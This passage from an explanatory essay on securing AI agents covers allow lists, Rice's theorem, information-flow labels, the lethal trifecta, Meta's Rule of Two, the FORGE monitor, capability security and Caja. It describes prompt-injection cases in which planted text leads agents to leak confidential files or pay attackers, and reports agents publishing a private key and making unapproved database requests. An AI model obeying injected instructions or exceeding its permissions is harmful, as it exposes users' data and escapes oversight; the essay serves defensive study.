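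Parser differentials are hard to rule out mainly because of how real parsers are written, rather than because of undecidability. Few are written as grammars, many spread their checks throughout a program, and they also accept texts that the official grammar forbids. Comparing trees wouldn't have helped with GitLab's servers, which produced the same tree but interpreted it differently.

### Rice's theorem and its limits

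A gate has a more serious theoretical limit when the action is to run a program. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a version of the theorem for the actions a program performs, such as commands to a device or changes to a file.

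No checker can always tell whether a program will delete a certain file. Suppose one could. Take any computation *C* and write a program that runs *C* and then deletes the file. This program deletes the file only if *C* finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do that.

Amer and colleagues apply this to a guard that inspects a model's output. If the model can produce any text, and the policy forbids harmful programs, no guard can block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A guard that blocks all the harmful programs must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

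This result has limits, which Amer and colleagues state carefully. It does not set a minimum error rate for guards in practice. A guard may also be safe but overcautious, as ShellPlan is when it refers a harmless command to a person. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect guard exists in principle, although no general procedure can construct one for every length. If a program is certain to stop within a known number of steps, one can find out what it does by running it somewhere safe.

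The limit also doesn't apply to software that monitors a program while it runs. If the forbidden actions are listed and the monitor can detect and stop every action, it only has to compare the next action with the list, without predicting what the program will do.

### Why a short list of complete actions escapes these limits

An allow list does not have to contain any programs. If the calendar assistant may move any of 20 meetings to any of 40 times, there are 800 possible calls, and the gate can decide on each by looking it up. A developer could compare two gates with such lists entry by entry, without any theory of grammars, and could try all 800 calls before anyone used the assistant.

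The list of allowed actions can also be infinite if the rule defining it is simple enough. For example, a gate can easily check that a payment is under 50 pounds, or that a message is one of three standard replies followed by a date. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out these checks, because it applies to what a program does when it runs, and these checks depend only on the form of the call.

Rice's theorem therefore doesn't prove that allow lists can't work. It does count against a common way of using them, in which the list includes a shell or a programming language and the gate tries to judge from the code whether running it would be safe. The practical problem with the calendar assistant's list is that its 800 calls are all of one kind, so the assistant isn't very useful.

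### When the same command has different effects

Even an allowlist entry that specifies the whole command can have an unpredictable effect. For example, a developer might allow `pytest`, a test command for Python projects, with no arguments. Like other test commands, it runs the project's own code, so its effect depends on that code, which can do anything the user's account can do.

Li writes the effects of a command as `Eff(s, σ)`, where *s* is the command and *σ* is the state it runs in, including the project folder, the other files on the machine and the settings that programs inherit. A gate that reads only *s* makes the same decision in every state, so if a command is harmless in one state and harmful in another, the gate is wrong in one of them, however well it parses the command.

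ShellPlan's theorem on effects therefore excludes programs that run project code. When Li replayed the SWE-bench runs with `pytest` on the list, 44 of the 398 commands ShellPlan admitted had an effect the policy prohibited. All 44 were `pytest` commands, and no attacker was involved. None of the 348 commands whose programs all had specifications had a prohibited effect, apart from the accepted updates to git's index.

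A gate can improve on this by checking the state of the system as well as the command. Jing's gate follows each path to the real file and checks which part of the disk it is in. It made the expected decision in all 61 cases of a fixed test set. In a separate experiment with 65 test commands and scripts, 25 did something forbidden without the gate and none did with it, and the gate blocked no harmless ones. Both tests were small, and Jing ran them on Jing's own system. Jing also reports that the gate can't carry the result of one statement over to the next or detect effects outside the file system.

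Any such check is valid only for the moment when the gate runs it. Jing therefore ties each approval to the specific file, its contents and the exact arguments, and lets the agent use it only once. ShellPlan rechecks an output path as it opens the file, after one of the reviews found that someone could swap a folder between the approval and the write.

To approve `pytest` in this way, a gate would have to tie its approval to the contents of every file the tests might run. A coding agent's job is to change those files, so each edit would cancel the approval. If the approval survives edits, an agent allowed to edit the project and run its tests can write the code that the permitted command runs.

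## Can permitted actions add up to a forbidden result?

Composition means combining individually permitted actions to get a result that none of them is meant to produce. Editing a project and then running its tests is an example.

The office assistant's list has the same problem. The assistant needs to read files and send messages every day. Reading the company's salary file reveals nothing to outsiders, and sending a message reveals only what the model writes in it. But if the assistant reads the salary file and then sends the contents to a stranger, the two calls together disclose the file. The gate parsed both calls correctly, and its author meant to permit both kinds. Script gadgets work similarly on web pages, where harmless markup and a trusted script can together run an attacker's code. STAC, a 2025 study of tool-chaining attacks, found that attackers can often get agents to do harm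 through a series of calls that each look harmless.

A gate that checks each call separately allows every sequence of permitted calls, in any order and of any length. It can prevent the leak only by permitting fewer calls, for example by removing the messaging function or limiting its recipients.

### Sequences and labels

A developer could try to list forbidden sequences as well as permitted calls. With 20 tools, there are 20⁴, or 160,000, possible sequences of four calls, even if no tool takes arguments. If one tool reads private files and another sends messages, 2,243 of those sequences include a read and a later send. The gate can't identify which of these leak data from the sequence alone, because the message may have nothing to do with the file.

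A single pattern could cover all 2,243 by forbidding messages after the assistant has read a private file. But it would also stop the assistant from telling a colleague when the user is free after reading the user's calendar. And it would miss a leak spread over two sessions, in which the assistant copies the salary file to an ordinary folder on Monday and sends the copy on Tuesday.

Information-flow control follows the data instead. The system labels data by source and secrecy, and checks the labels before the data reaches an action. Anything a tool produces inherits the labels of everything that went into it:

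`labels(output) = labels(input 1) ∪ labels(input 2) ∪ …`

If the system stores labels with files, Monday's copy keeps the original's "secret" label, and one rule against sending secret data to outsiders covers both days. Each tool needs one description of how it passes on labels. Adding a 21st tool means writing one more description, even though it adds 34,481 possible sequences of four calls.

Labels are hard to track through a model because its next call may depend on anything it has read, whereas a function that adds up a column of figures has known inputs. A cautious system must therefore give the call every label in the conversation, so after the assistant has read the salary file, even a message about lunch counts as secret.

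### Can a right leak?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied a similar problem, involving rights instead of data, in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They asked whether the users of a shared computer could combine permitted operations so that somebody gained a right they were never meant to have.

Their model describes the computer's state as an access matrix. It has a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, which may be a file or another subject. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. In one of their examples, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, then lets Joe run the first and read the second:

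| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | | | own | own |
| Joe | | | execute | read |

Only commands can change the matrix. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, makes a fixed series of changes. It can add or delete rights, and create or destroy subjects and objects. Here, one command creates a file and makes its creator the owner, and another lets a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

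A command leaks a right if it adds that right to a cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is safe for the right if no sequence of commands can lead to a leak. Many leaks are intended, since people share files on purpose. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing the trusted subjects from the matrix first, then asking whether the remaining subjects could spread the right further.

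They proved that no procedure can answer this question for every system. They constructed a set of commands that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a memory tape. Each subject represents one cell of the tape. The subject's rights over itself record the symbol in that cell, and one extra right marks the machine's position and current state. A particular right appears in the matrix only if the computation reaches its final state. A procedure that could always detect leaks could therefore determine whether any computation finishes, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

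The question can be answered for some restricted systems. If every command makes only one change, a procedure can always answer it, but few real systems are that simple, since even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two changes. Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the 1976 analysis of how hard this case is, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. If no command can create anything, the matrix has a limited number of possible states, so a program could in principle check them all. Harrison and colleagues showed that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which probably means the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the matrix.

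Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, instead studied one system with fixed rules, the take-grant model. They warned that simple protection operations can interact in very complex ways, and that people who reason about them informally often miss the gaps an attacker could use. The model is a graph in which arrows between subjects and objects carry rights. A subject with the "take" right over another can take any right the other holds. A subject with the "grant" right over another can give it any of its own rights. Subjects can also create new objects and remove rights they hold.

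With these rules, an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the size of the graph whether a right can reach a given subject, even though subjects may create any number of new objects. If every node in the graph is an active user or program, the algorithm only has to look for a chain of take and grant arrows, pointing in either direction, between a holder of the right and the subject who shouldn't get it. In exchange for this speed, designers give up the ability to add their own conditions to the rules. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, describes later models by Minsky and Sandhu that explored the boundary between the two 1976 results.

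### What the theorem means for a fixed set of tools

The 1976 theorem is about commands that change who has which rights, so it does not show that proving an agent's tools safe in combination is always impossible. If the office assistant can only read files and send mail, its tools never change the matrix, so no right can leak in the theorem's sense. The theorem becomes relevant when tools can share folders, create accounts, install other tools or edit the permission rules.

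Even then, it rules out only a method that works for every system. Harrison and colleagues stress that people can still prove a particular system safe.

A proof that nobody can gain a forbidden access right doesn't rule out a leak of data. Suppose Joe can read Sam's file, Data, but can't let anyone else read it because only Sam owns it. Joe can still create a new file, copy the contents of Data into it and let everybody read the copy. Everyone can then read what Data contained, although nobody has gained the right to read Data itself. The matrix used by Harrison and colleagues records only who has access to what, not what the files contain. An assistant that can read files and send messages could leak a file's contents in the same way, without changing who has the right to read the file.

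### Choosing tools before reading anything

A developer can prevent some compositions by giving the agent only the tools that the current task needs. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple version of this on the benchmark of the same name, which Cardei and colleagues later used to test CoDA. The benchmark originally had 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, each of which pairs a user's task with planted instructions that serve an attacker's goal. Ordinary code checks whether the user or the attacker got what they wanted, because the planted text might have fooled a language model judge too.

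Their tool filter has the model choose the tools for a task before it reads any untrusted data. The chosen tools act as a short allow list based only on the user's request. If the user wants a summary of their e-mail, the model can choose only the function for reading mail, and then an instruction hidden in a message can't make the agent send anything.

With GPT-4o, the filter reduced the share of successful attacks from about half to 7.5%. It worked well because many of the user tasks only required reading, while the attackers' goals required sending or changing something. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but this reason doesn't depend on the model.

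In 17% of the tests, however, the tools that the user's task required were also sufficient for the attack. For instance, paying a bill and paying an attacker both require the payment function. The vendor case has the same problem, because the user asked the assistant to read a document and send an e-mail. In that 17% of tests, only the model's own resistance could stop the attack, so this figure matters more for containment than the 7.5%.

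The filter also fails if the agent can't determine in advance which tools it will need, as when the user asks it to do whatever jobs are listed in an e-mail. In a long conversation, an attacker could plant an instruction to wait until a later task makes the right tool available. Removing tools doesn't help if the attacker only wants to influence the agent's answer, for example by putting an instruction in a hotel's listing to recommend that hotel.

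### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives users a rule that they can apply without analysing any code. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving one agent all of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world

Anyone who gets text in front of the model may be able to direct all its tools. To steal data this way, an attacker needs untrusted content to carry the instructions, private data that the model can read, and a way for the model to send that data out.

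Outside communication is hard to rule out. Any tool that makes a web request can carry data out, and so can a link that the user clicks. A single tool can also supply everything the attacker needs. Willison's example is a connector for the code-sharing site GitHub that could read public bug reports, which anyone can write, read private projects, and publish proposed changes. Companies had fixed many such leaks in their own products, usually by blocking the route by which data left, but they can't vet every set of tools that users assemble from different suppliers.

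The trifecta covers only data theft, so it misses an injected instruction to delete a customer's records, which doesn't require sending anything out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Under this rule, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate externally. Meta modelled the rule partly on the trifecta and partly on a 2019 rule for programmers working on the Chromium browser. Willison (2025) reports in *Chromium Docs* that the Chromium rule forbids combining untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privileges.

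Meta applies its rule to an assistant that has all three properties because it reads a user's inbox and writes replies. The developer could let it process mail only from trusted senders, test it in an environment with no real data, let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. An agent may also change its properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

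In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" was meant to include any system that matters to the user's security. Meta also changed "safe" to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but leaves developers to decide which systems matter, and a system that seems unimportant may be connected to an important one.

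Both rules also address only prompt injection. Meta states that its rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. One of Meta's approved examples is a coding agent that can change parts of a company's production systems but reads only trusted data. Such an agent could still delete the wrong database or pursue a goal of its own. If a job requires all three properties, Meta relies on human approval or another reliable check, but it warns that users may confirm requests blindly.

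### Checking what led to an action

Most useful assistants need all three parts of the trifecta at some point, but few of their individual actions need all three. FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built, checks each action for a similar combination instead of checking the agent as a whole.

While the agent works, FORGE records each message, tool call and result as a point in an event graph. It draws an arrow from each event to any later event that may depend on it. In the vendor case, arrows lead from the vendor's document and the confidential file to the attempted e-mail. Before the e-mail goes out, FORGE checks it against rules written in Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from a database of facts. This is the most important rule for the vendor case:

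`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

This rule blocks an action *a* if *a* sends something outside, may have been influenced by untrusted input, and may contain secret data. Other rules pass these labels along the arrows, so the number of steps between the confidential file and the e-mail makes no difference. If the assistant had read only the vendor's document, FORGE could have let it e-mail a summary to an outsider. The gate that permits only colleagues' addresses would have blocked that summary.

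FORGE avoids the undecidability that Harrison and colleagues found because it checks one action against a finite set of recorded facts, using Datalog rules that always produce an answer. In one set of tests, the typical check took less than a millisecond.

FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor before it takes effect and the graph includes every relevant event and dependency. A missing dependency can hide a leak, so FORGE assumes that everything in a conversation may influence the model's next reply. Any unnecessary dependencies this adds can only block harmless work. FORGE can't check code that opens its own network connection outside the monitored functions.

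Palumbo and colleagues ran AgentDojo's tasks with GPT-4o and two sets of FORGE rules. The strict rules, taken from an earlier system called FIDES, forbid consequential actions once the conversation contains untrusted content. The looser rules check whether the user asked for an action's effect and whether the action's target came from an acceptable source. The table shows averages over five rounds, each with 97 harmless runs and 949 attacks.

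| Protection | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 25.2% |
| Tool filter | 72.4% | 4.2% |
| FORGE, strict rules | 32.2% | 1.0% |
| FORGE, looser rules | 57.3% | 0.8% |

For the FORGE rows, an attack doesn't count as successful if FORGE blocked all the calls it needed. The strict rules more than halved the number of completed tasks because they treat everything a model writes as tainted. The looser rules stopped about as many attacks and let the agent complete many more tasks, though still fewer than with the tool filter. Other designs, such as CaMeL, instead keep untrusted data away from the part of the agent that plans the work.

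When the agent also saw the user's request again after every batch of tool results, only 0.2% of attacks succeeded under the looser rules. The successful attacks targeted the agent's final answer to the user, which FORGE did not check in this test.

Rules about past events can also require something to have happened. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to stop a coding agent from publishing its work until security scans had covered every recent edit. In another test, several agents together looked for links between drugs and health problems, and each needed a supervisor's approval before using a government database. Without FORGE, they made 40 unapproved requests in 15 trials. With FORGE, they made none and still answered all 15 questions correctly. A plain list can't express a rule like this, because whether a request is allowed depends on whether it has already been approved.

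### A leak without an attacker

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak that doesn't involve an attacker. A user asks a coding agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later asks it to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains a private key for an online service, so the agent publishes the key as well. The Brown University team saw this happen with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

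The agent did what the user asked both times. Neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two would have flagged the problem, because the agent read nothing from an untrusted source. FORGE's rule for the vendor case wouldn't have blocked the publication either, since it applies only if untrusted input may have influenced the action. A rule against sending any secret outside would have blocked it if the system had labelled the key as secret.

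Adam and colleagues built a prototype that applies a new policy to every tool call. If the project contains a key, the policy can hide the key file from the publishing command or cut off the command's network access. Because the tools may come from unknown developers, a program first analyses each tool's code to find operations such as writing files or using the network. The tool's developer must put a small sandbox around each such operation, and the program checks that these sandboxes are in place.

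The team tested the prototype on three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. Besides the published key, the harmful versions included an agent that saved a key in the wrong folder and a file-writing tool that secretly reported its use to an outside server. The prototype made the right decision in all six cases. A sandbox with one fixed policy for all the tools was right in only three, and it allowed the agent to publish the project both with and without the key. Code analysis alone was right in five, but it wrongly blocked the agent from saving a file in the correct folder.

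The test covered only six cases, and the prototype relied on something else to supply the correct policy for each call. The team also told the agent whether the copied file contained a key. The results are therefore evidence that software can enforce such a policy, but not that it can recognise a secret by itself. The prototype analyses only tools written in Rust, and Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms with Python and JavaScript, which many tools use.

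Any system that judges a series of actions may detect a problem only after several of them have taken effect. If it refuses the fourth call of five, the first three may already have changed files and left the work half done. Adam and colleagues suggest treating all the calls for one request as a transaction, so that the system either completes every change or makes none. That could work for files, but the system can't take back an e-mail it has already sent.

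## What does capability security offer that a list does not?

An allow list specifies which calls an agent may make and leaves the agent free to combine them. Capability security instead controls which references a program holds. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. A program without a reference to the salary file can't open the file, even if it has the file's name.

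In 1966, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described an early capability design for computers that run many people's programs at once. Each computation had a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a block of memory, and recorded what the computation could do with it, for example read it but not write to it. To use the object, the program gave the entry's position in the list.

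With an allow list, an agent writes the name of a file, and the gate then checks whether the agent may use that file. A C-list is also a list of permissions, but in the 1966 design a program could use an object only through an entry in the list that carried the right to it. A program could also start another program and grant it some of its own capabilities, in a weaker form if necessary. A debugging tool could therefore test faulty code without putting the user's other files at risk.

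### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive debugging output.

Tymshare's programmers changed the compiler to collect statistics on how customers used the programming language. The compiler wrote the statistics to a file called STAT in its own directory, SYSX, so the programmers gave it a licence to write to any file in SYSX. The same directory contained BILL, the company's billing records.

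A customer who had learned the name of the billing file, BILL, asked the compiler to write its debugging output there. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked whether the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. It did, so the operating system opened the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The customer had no right to change BILL, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

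Hardy considers several repairs. The compiler could refuse output files in other directories, but customers had good reasons to use them. It could refuse files in SYSX, but some people might have legitimate access to that directory. It could use a deny list that named BILL, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

Tymshare's programmers instead let the compiler specify whether it was using its own licence or the customer's rights. This would have prevented the accident, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority, and not all authority concerned files. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained 14 "and"s and "or"s.

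The compiler had authority from two sources, and a file name didn't indicate which one to use. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one capability for STAT, and the customer would pass the compiler another for the output file. The customer couldn't pass a capability for BILL without having one, and the compiler wouldn't need any file names. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, describes a similar fix for Unix systems. A separate program with little authority opens the debugging file, then passes the open file to the compiler.

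### The same mistake in an office assistant

Suppose a company's staff all share one office assistant, whose account can read every file. An intern asks it to summarise the salary file. The gate allows the request because the assistant may read that file, and the intern gets the summary. The assistant has become a confused deputy, like the compiler.

In the vendor case, the misleading name comes from a document instead of a user. The assistant is allowed to send mail because the user needs it to, but the address comes from the vendor's text. The gate receives a call to a permitted function with a well-formed recipient, and nothing in the call shows that the permission and the address came from different people. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that web agents will create huge numbers of confusable deputies and recommends capabilities as a remedy.

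With capabilities, the user could give the assistant one reference for reading the vendor's document and another for sending a message back to the user. The document could still contain a stranger's address or the name of the salary file, but the assistant couldn't use them to message the stranger or open the file. A list can do almost as well if someone writes a new one for each task, as CoDA does when it makes Alice the only permitted recipient. A permanent list gives weaker protection because it has to include every file and recipient that any task might need.

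### Selecting, weakening, passing on and taking back

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls authority "ambient" when a program exercises it without selecting it. The paper compares this to doors without keys, which open by themselves for the right person. Unix file permissions work this way. When a program asks for a file by name, the operating system checks which user the program is running for, and the program can't state which of its rights it means to use. In a system without ambient authority, whoever wanted a document printed would have to give the printing program a reference to it.

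Attenuation means making a reference that does less than the original. West (2008), in *Some Thoughts Regarding Caja*, gives the example of a valet key, which lets a parking attendant drive a car, while the owner's key does much more. A programmer can make a read-only reference to a file by wrapping the file in a small object:

`readOnly = { read: () => file.read() }`

A program that receives `readOnly` can read the file but can't change or delete it, because the object has no function for that and doesn't reveal `file` itself.

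Programs can also delegate access by passing on a reference. If Alice, Bob and Carol are programs, Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if Alice already has references to both. This limits how far rights can spread, because two groups of programs with no chain of references between them cannot create one. Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can decide, for every system, whether a right can leak, but under this fixed rule a designer can isolate a group of programs by leaving out references between it and the rest.

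To be able to revoke Bob's access to Carol later, Alice needs to create a forwarder that passes Bob's messages to Carol and that Alice can switch off, and give Bob a reference to it. When Alice switches it off, the reference stops working for Bob and for any program Bob passed it to. A user could lend an assistant a calendar for an afternoon in this way, then end the loan without finding out which other programs the assistant had given access to.

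### Are capabilities just access lists in another form?

Miller, Yee and Shapiro dispute three beliefs about capabilities: that they are equivalent to access lists, that nobody can revoke them, and that nobody can stop them from spreading. The forwarder, which D. D. Redell had already described in 1974, counters the claim about revocation.

The claim of equivalence comes from the access matrix. In the example with Sam and Joe, the column for the file Data is its access list, which shows that Sam owns the file and Joe may read it. Joe's row gives his capabilities, which are to execute Code and read Data. Since the rows and columns belong to the same table, it may seem to make no difference which a system stores.

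Miller and colleagues answer that the table omits how programs refer to resources and how the entries change. A system with access lists needs a separate set of names, such as file paths, and anyone can pass one of those names to a program. In practice, access lists name user accounts rather than individual programs, because programs start and stop too often to keep such lists up to date. Every program a user starts then gets all of that user's rights, whereas a capability system can give each running program its own rights. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different.

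An attacker can confuse an agent that has an allow list, as the customer confused the compiler, because the agent requests things by name without specifying which right to use. The list can look like a set of capabilities because, like a row of the matrix, it belongs to the agent and specifies what the agent may use.

The claim that capabilities always spread comes largely from an argument that W. E. Boebert published in 1984. In Boebert's example, a program with low clearance has the right to write to a low-security file and stores that right in the file itself. A program with high clearance reads the file, obtains the right, and uses it to copy secrets into the file. This works only if programs can store capabilities wherever they can store data. Most capability systems, including KeyKOS, an operating system that Hardy helped develop, keep capabilities separate from data, so programs can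 exchange data without exchanging rights.

Boebert's argument does hold for systems in which a capability is just a secret string of characters. The private key that Adam and colleagues saw a coding agent publish was such a capability, because anyone who copied it could use the service. Such keys do not provide the protection that Miller and colleagues describe, since an agent can copy a key into any message it writes.

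In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro explain why others had "proved" that capability systems could not enforce such policies. The earlier analyses considered only how references connected programs, not what the programs did, so they could not account for a forwarder that blocks a request.

*Capability Myths Demolished* did not convince everyone. Miller (2003) reported in *Notice of New Thread* that the USENIX Security conference had rejected it. Frantz (2015), in an e-mail also titled *Capability Myths Demolished*, quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the capability model. The complaint is weak for revocation, because a forwarder is an ordinary program that needs no extension. Gutmann (2015) objected, in a reply with the same title, that theoretical solutions do not necessarily work in practice. That objection is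 harder to dismiss without looking at a system that people used.

### Designing the connections

When one program passes another a reference, it also decides what the recipient can do with the thing referenced. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, explains this with the instruction `bob.foo(carol)`, in which Alice asks Bob to do something and passes Bob a reference to Carol. Alice composes Bob with Carol for some purpose, but a plain reference lets Bob use all of Carol's public functions indefinitely, which is often more than that purpose requires. Alice can put an object between them that forwards only the messages Bob needs to send.

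Under capability rules, two components can't interact until somebody connects them. Suppose an assistant uses a translation program from an unknown supplier. If the program gets only a text and a place to put the translation, it can't send the text to its supplier, whatever code it contains, though it can still translate badly.

Miller contrasts this with running the card game Solitaire on an ordinary operating system. Solitaire needs some memory and processing time, a window, the player's clicks, and one file for saving the score. But it could also delete any of the player's files, or search the player's e-mail and sell what it found. The alternative at the time was to run it as an applet, a program with almost no rights, which could not even save the score. In Miller's view, people had only these two choices because their systems could not easily grant anything in between.

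A program's references alone don't show everything it can do, so Miller distinguishes permission (direct access to something) from authority (the ability to cause effects, including through other programs). If Bob has no reference to the salary file but Alice will answer his questions about it, Bob has authority to learn its contents but not permission to read it. A reviewer must therefore read Alice's code as well as the diagram of references. Joe's copy of Data, which everyone could read, posed the same problem.

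### How Caja ran strangers' scripts

Google's Caja applied these ideas to the web. HTML sanitizers protect a page by removing strangers' scripts, so the page also loses anything useful those scripts would have done. In *Caja*, Miller, Samuel and colleagues (2008) complained that such sanitizers "disinfect the patient but leave a corpse". They wanted to let a website accept a stranger's script and decide exactly what that script could affect.

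A script in a web page normally has a lot of ambient authority, because it can refer by name to the page's contents and the browser's functions. Caja removed this authority using a program called the cajoler. The cajoler first rejected scripts that used certain features, such as `eval`, which runs text as code. It then rewrote each script it accepted, adding checks that ran with the script. If a script used a name it had not defined, the rewritten version looked for that name in an object called `imports`, which the website supplied.

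For instance, a weather script might get a reference to one box on the page, where it could display the forecast. It couldn't reach a banking script on the same page, because nothing in its `imports` led there. The two scripts could otherwise have exchanged messages by changing an object they shared, so Caja froze JavaScript's shared built-in objects.

The browser's own objects were too powerful to give to untrusted code, so Caja gave it trusted wrappers instead. These wrappers were ordinary JavaScript with full access to the page. The Caja specification compares them to the parts of an operating system that control devices, and warns that such code is easy to get wrong.

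### What researchers proved about such systems

In *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (2010), Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly asked whether rules like Caja's keep scripts apart. They first found flaws in two simpler systems, Yahoo!'s ADsafe for advertisements and Facebook's FBJS for applications on its pages.

ADsafe gave advertisements a library of functions meant to be safe, but one could return an object through which an advertisement could reach everything on the page, and another could return one of the browser's own unwrapped objects. A third checked a value from the advertisement and then read it again, although the value could change in between. In Facebook's FBJS, applications could reach JavaScript's shared built-in functions through inheritance. Two applications could use these to communicate secretly, and a malicious one could change functions that Facebook's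 own code relied on. ADsafe's developer promptly fixed its flaws, and Facebook was working on a repair when the paper appeared.

Most of these flaws gave a script access that nobody meant to grant. To rule this out, Maffeis and colleagues defined a property called authority safety. In a language with this property, running one script can change another script's authority only if the first writes something the second can read. The second can then gain at most the first script's authority, plus rights over newly created objects.

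Let `auth(H, t)` be a set that includes every read and write that a script *t* could perform, starting from the memory state *H*. Suppose several scripts run one after another. Maffeis and colleagues proved that authority safety keeps them isolated under two conditions:

- No script's set contains a write to anything that a later script's set allows it to read.
- No script's set contains an action that the website forbids.

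They also proved that every language that is capability safe by their definition is also authority safe, and that a subset of JavaScript based on Caja is capability safe. So the website's developers only have to check what they give each script at the start, not every sequence of actions the scripts might take.

This guarantee is also possible without capabilities. Maffeis and colleagues proved authority safety for a larger part of JavaScript that does not follow the capability model and relies partly on a deny list of names. They value capabilities mainly as a structured way for language designers to manage authority.

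The proof covers Caja's core language but not the translation into it from the fuller language that Caja also accepted. It is also based on the third edition of the JavaScript standard, and browsers later added features.

### How Caja failed

Some of those new features broke Caja. Reid (2017) explains in *Caja Security Advisory 2017-11-14* that browsers had introduced more ways to run text as code. Caja had no rule against them because its developers had not known about them, and Reid calls the result a "complete breach of the Caja sandbox".

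Other flaws came from the browser and from the code around the core language. Mozilla (2015) fixed a Firefox bug that let code add to objects Caja had locked. Reid (2016), in *Caja security advisory 2016-05-31*, describes an optional wrapper that was a confused deputy because it did not check its arguments well enough. A stranger's script could make it call the website's functions.

Caja also had to clean HTML, and there it failed as the sanitizers did. When it found a forbidden element, it kept the element but gave it a harmless name. According to *Caja Security Advisory 2019-06-06* (Reid, 2019), renaming an element could change how the browser parsed its contents, turning text into markup that Caja had never filtered.

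Google Docs users could write scripts that displayed their own web content, and Google relied on Caja to contain that content. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Vulnerabilities in Caja Tool* reports that Bentkowski, who also found the DOMPurify bypasses, discovered Caja flaws that an attacker could have used for cross-site scripting on Google Docs.

Google archived Caja on 31 January 2021, saying that nobody had kept it up to date with web security research and that several vulnerabilities had come to light as a result. It advised users of Caja's HTML sanitizer to switch to the one in Google's Closure library. Some developers had disliked Caja from the start. West accepted that it was necessary in practice but complained that it broke progressive enhancement, which means building pages that work without scripts and then adding scripts as extras.

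Each flaw in these advisories broke one of the theorem's assumptions, such as which features the language has or whether the browser keeps a frozen object frozen, so none of them contradicts the theorem. They still show a serious failing in Caja as a product, because its users needed all the assumptions to hold. Hardy had warned that systems which add capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes get the disadvantages of both, and argued that capabilities must be the foundation. Caja had to build on JavaScript and the browser, which kept changing. A developer who adds capabilities to an agent that also has an ordinary shell would face a similar problem, since every shell command would still run with the user's ambient authority.

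The approach continued after Caja ended. *Google Caja*, an account by one of the product's designers, credits Mark Miller's advocacy for the freezing function now in standard JavaScript, and says the work goes on under the names Secure ECMAScript and Hardened JavaScript. Course slides by Van Cutsem teach programmers to give each module of a JavaScript program only the authority it needs.

### Good references and bad decisions

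A capability limits what a program can do, but the program still chooses how to act within those limits. The assistant that booked gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list. If it had held a reference that covered only its own user's bookings, it could not have done this, but it could still have booked the wrong class or cancelled one that the user wanted.

People can also grant the wrong capability. If a user means to share one report but passes a reference to the whole folder, the system accepts the reference because it has no record of what the user meant. Attenuation helps only if someone works out which narrower right the task needs.

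Even a program that selects its rights can select the wrong one. Miller, Yee and Shapiro warn that a program with several keys can still become a confused deputy if it tries them all until one opens the door. It has to remember what each key is for. A language model might hold one reference to the salary file, for a question from the finance department, and another for writing to an outside customer. An instruction in the customer's message could lead the model to use both and send the customer the salaries, and each use would be valid. A diagram of the references would show that this leak is possible, because one program holds both. To prevent it, the designer would have to divide the work so that no part of the assistant can both read the customer's message and obtain the salaries.

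## How well do capability designs work for language-model agents?

In April 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing an assistant's work between two large language models (LLMs), a design known as the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. Text from outside goes only to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers as named variables. The privileged model can, for example, have the software show the user a stored summary without receiving the summary itself. An instruction hidden in the outside text therefore can't reach the model that controls the tools.

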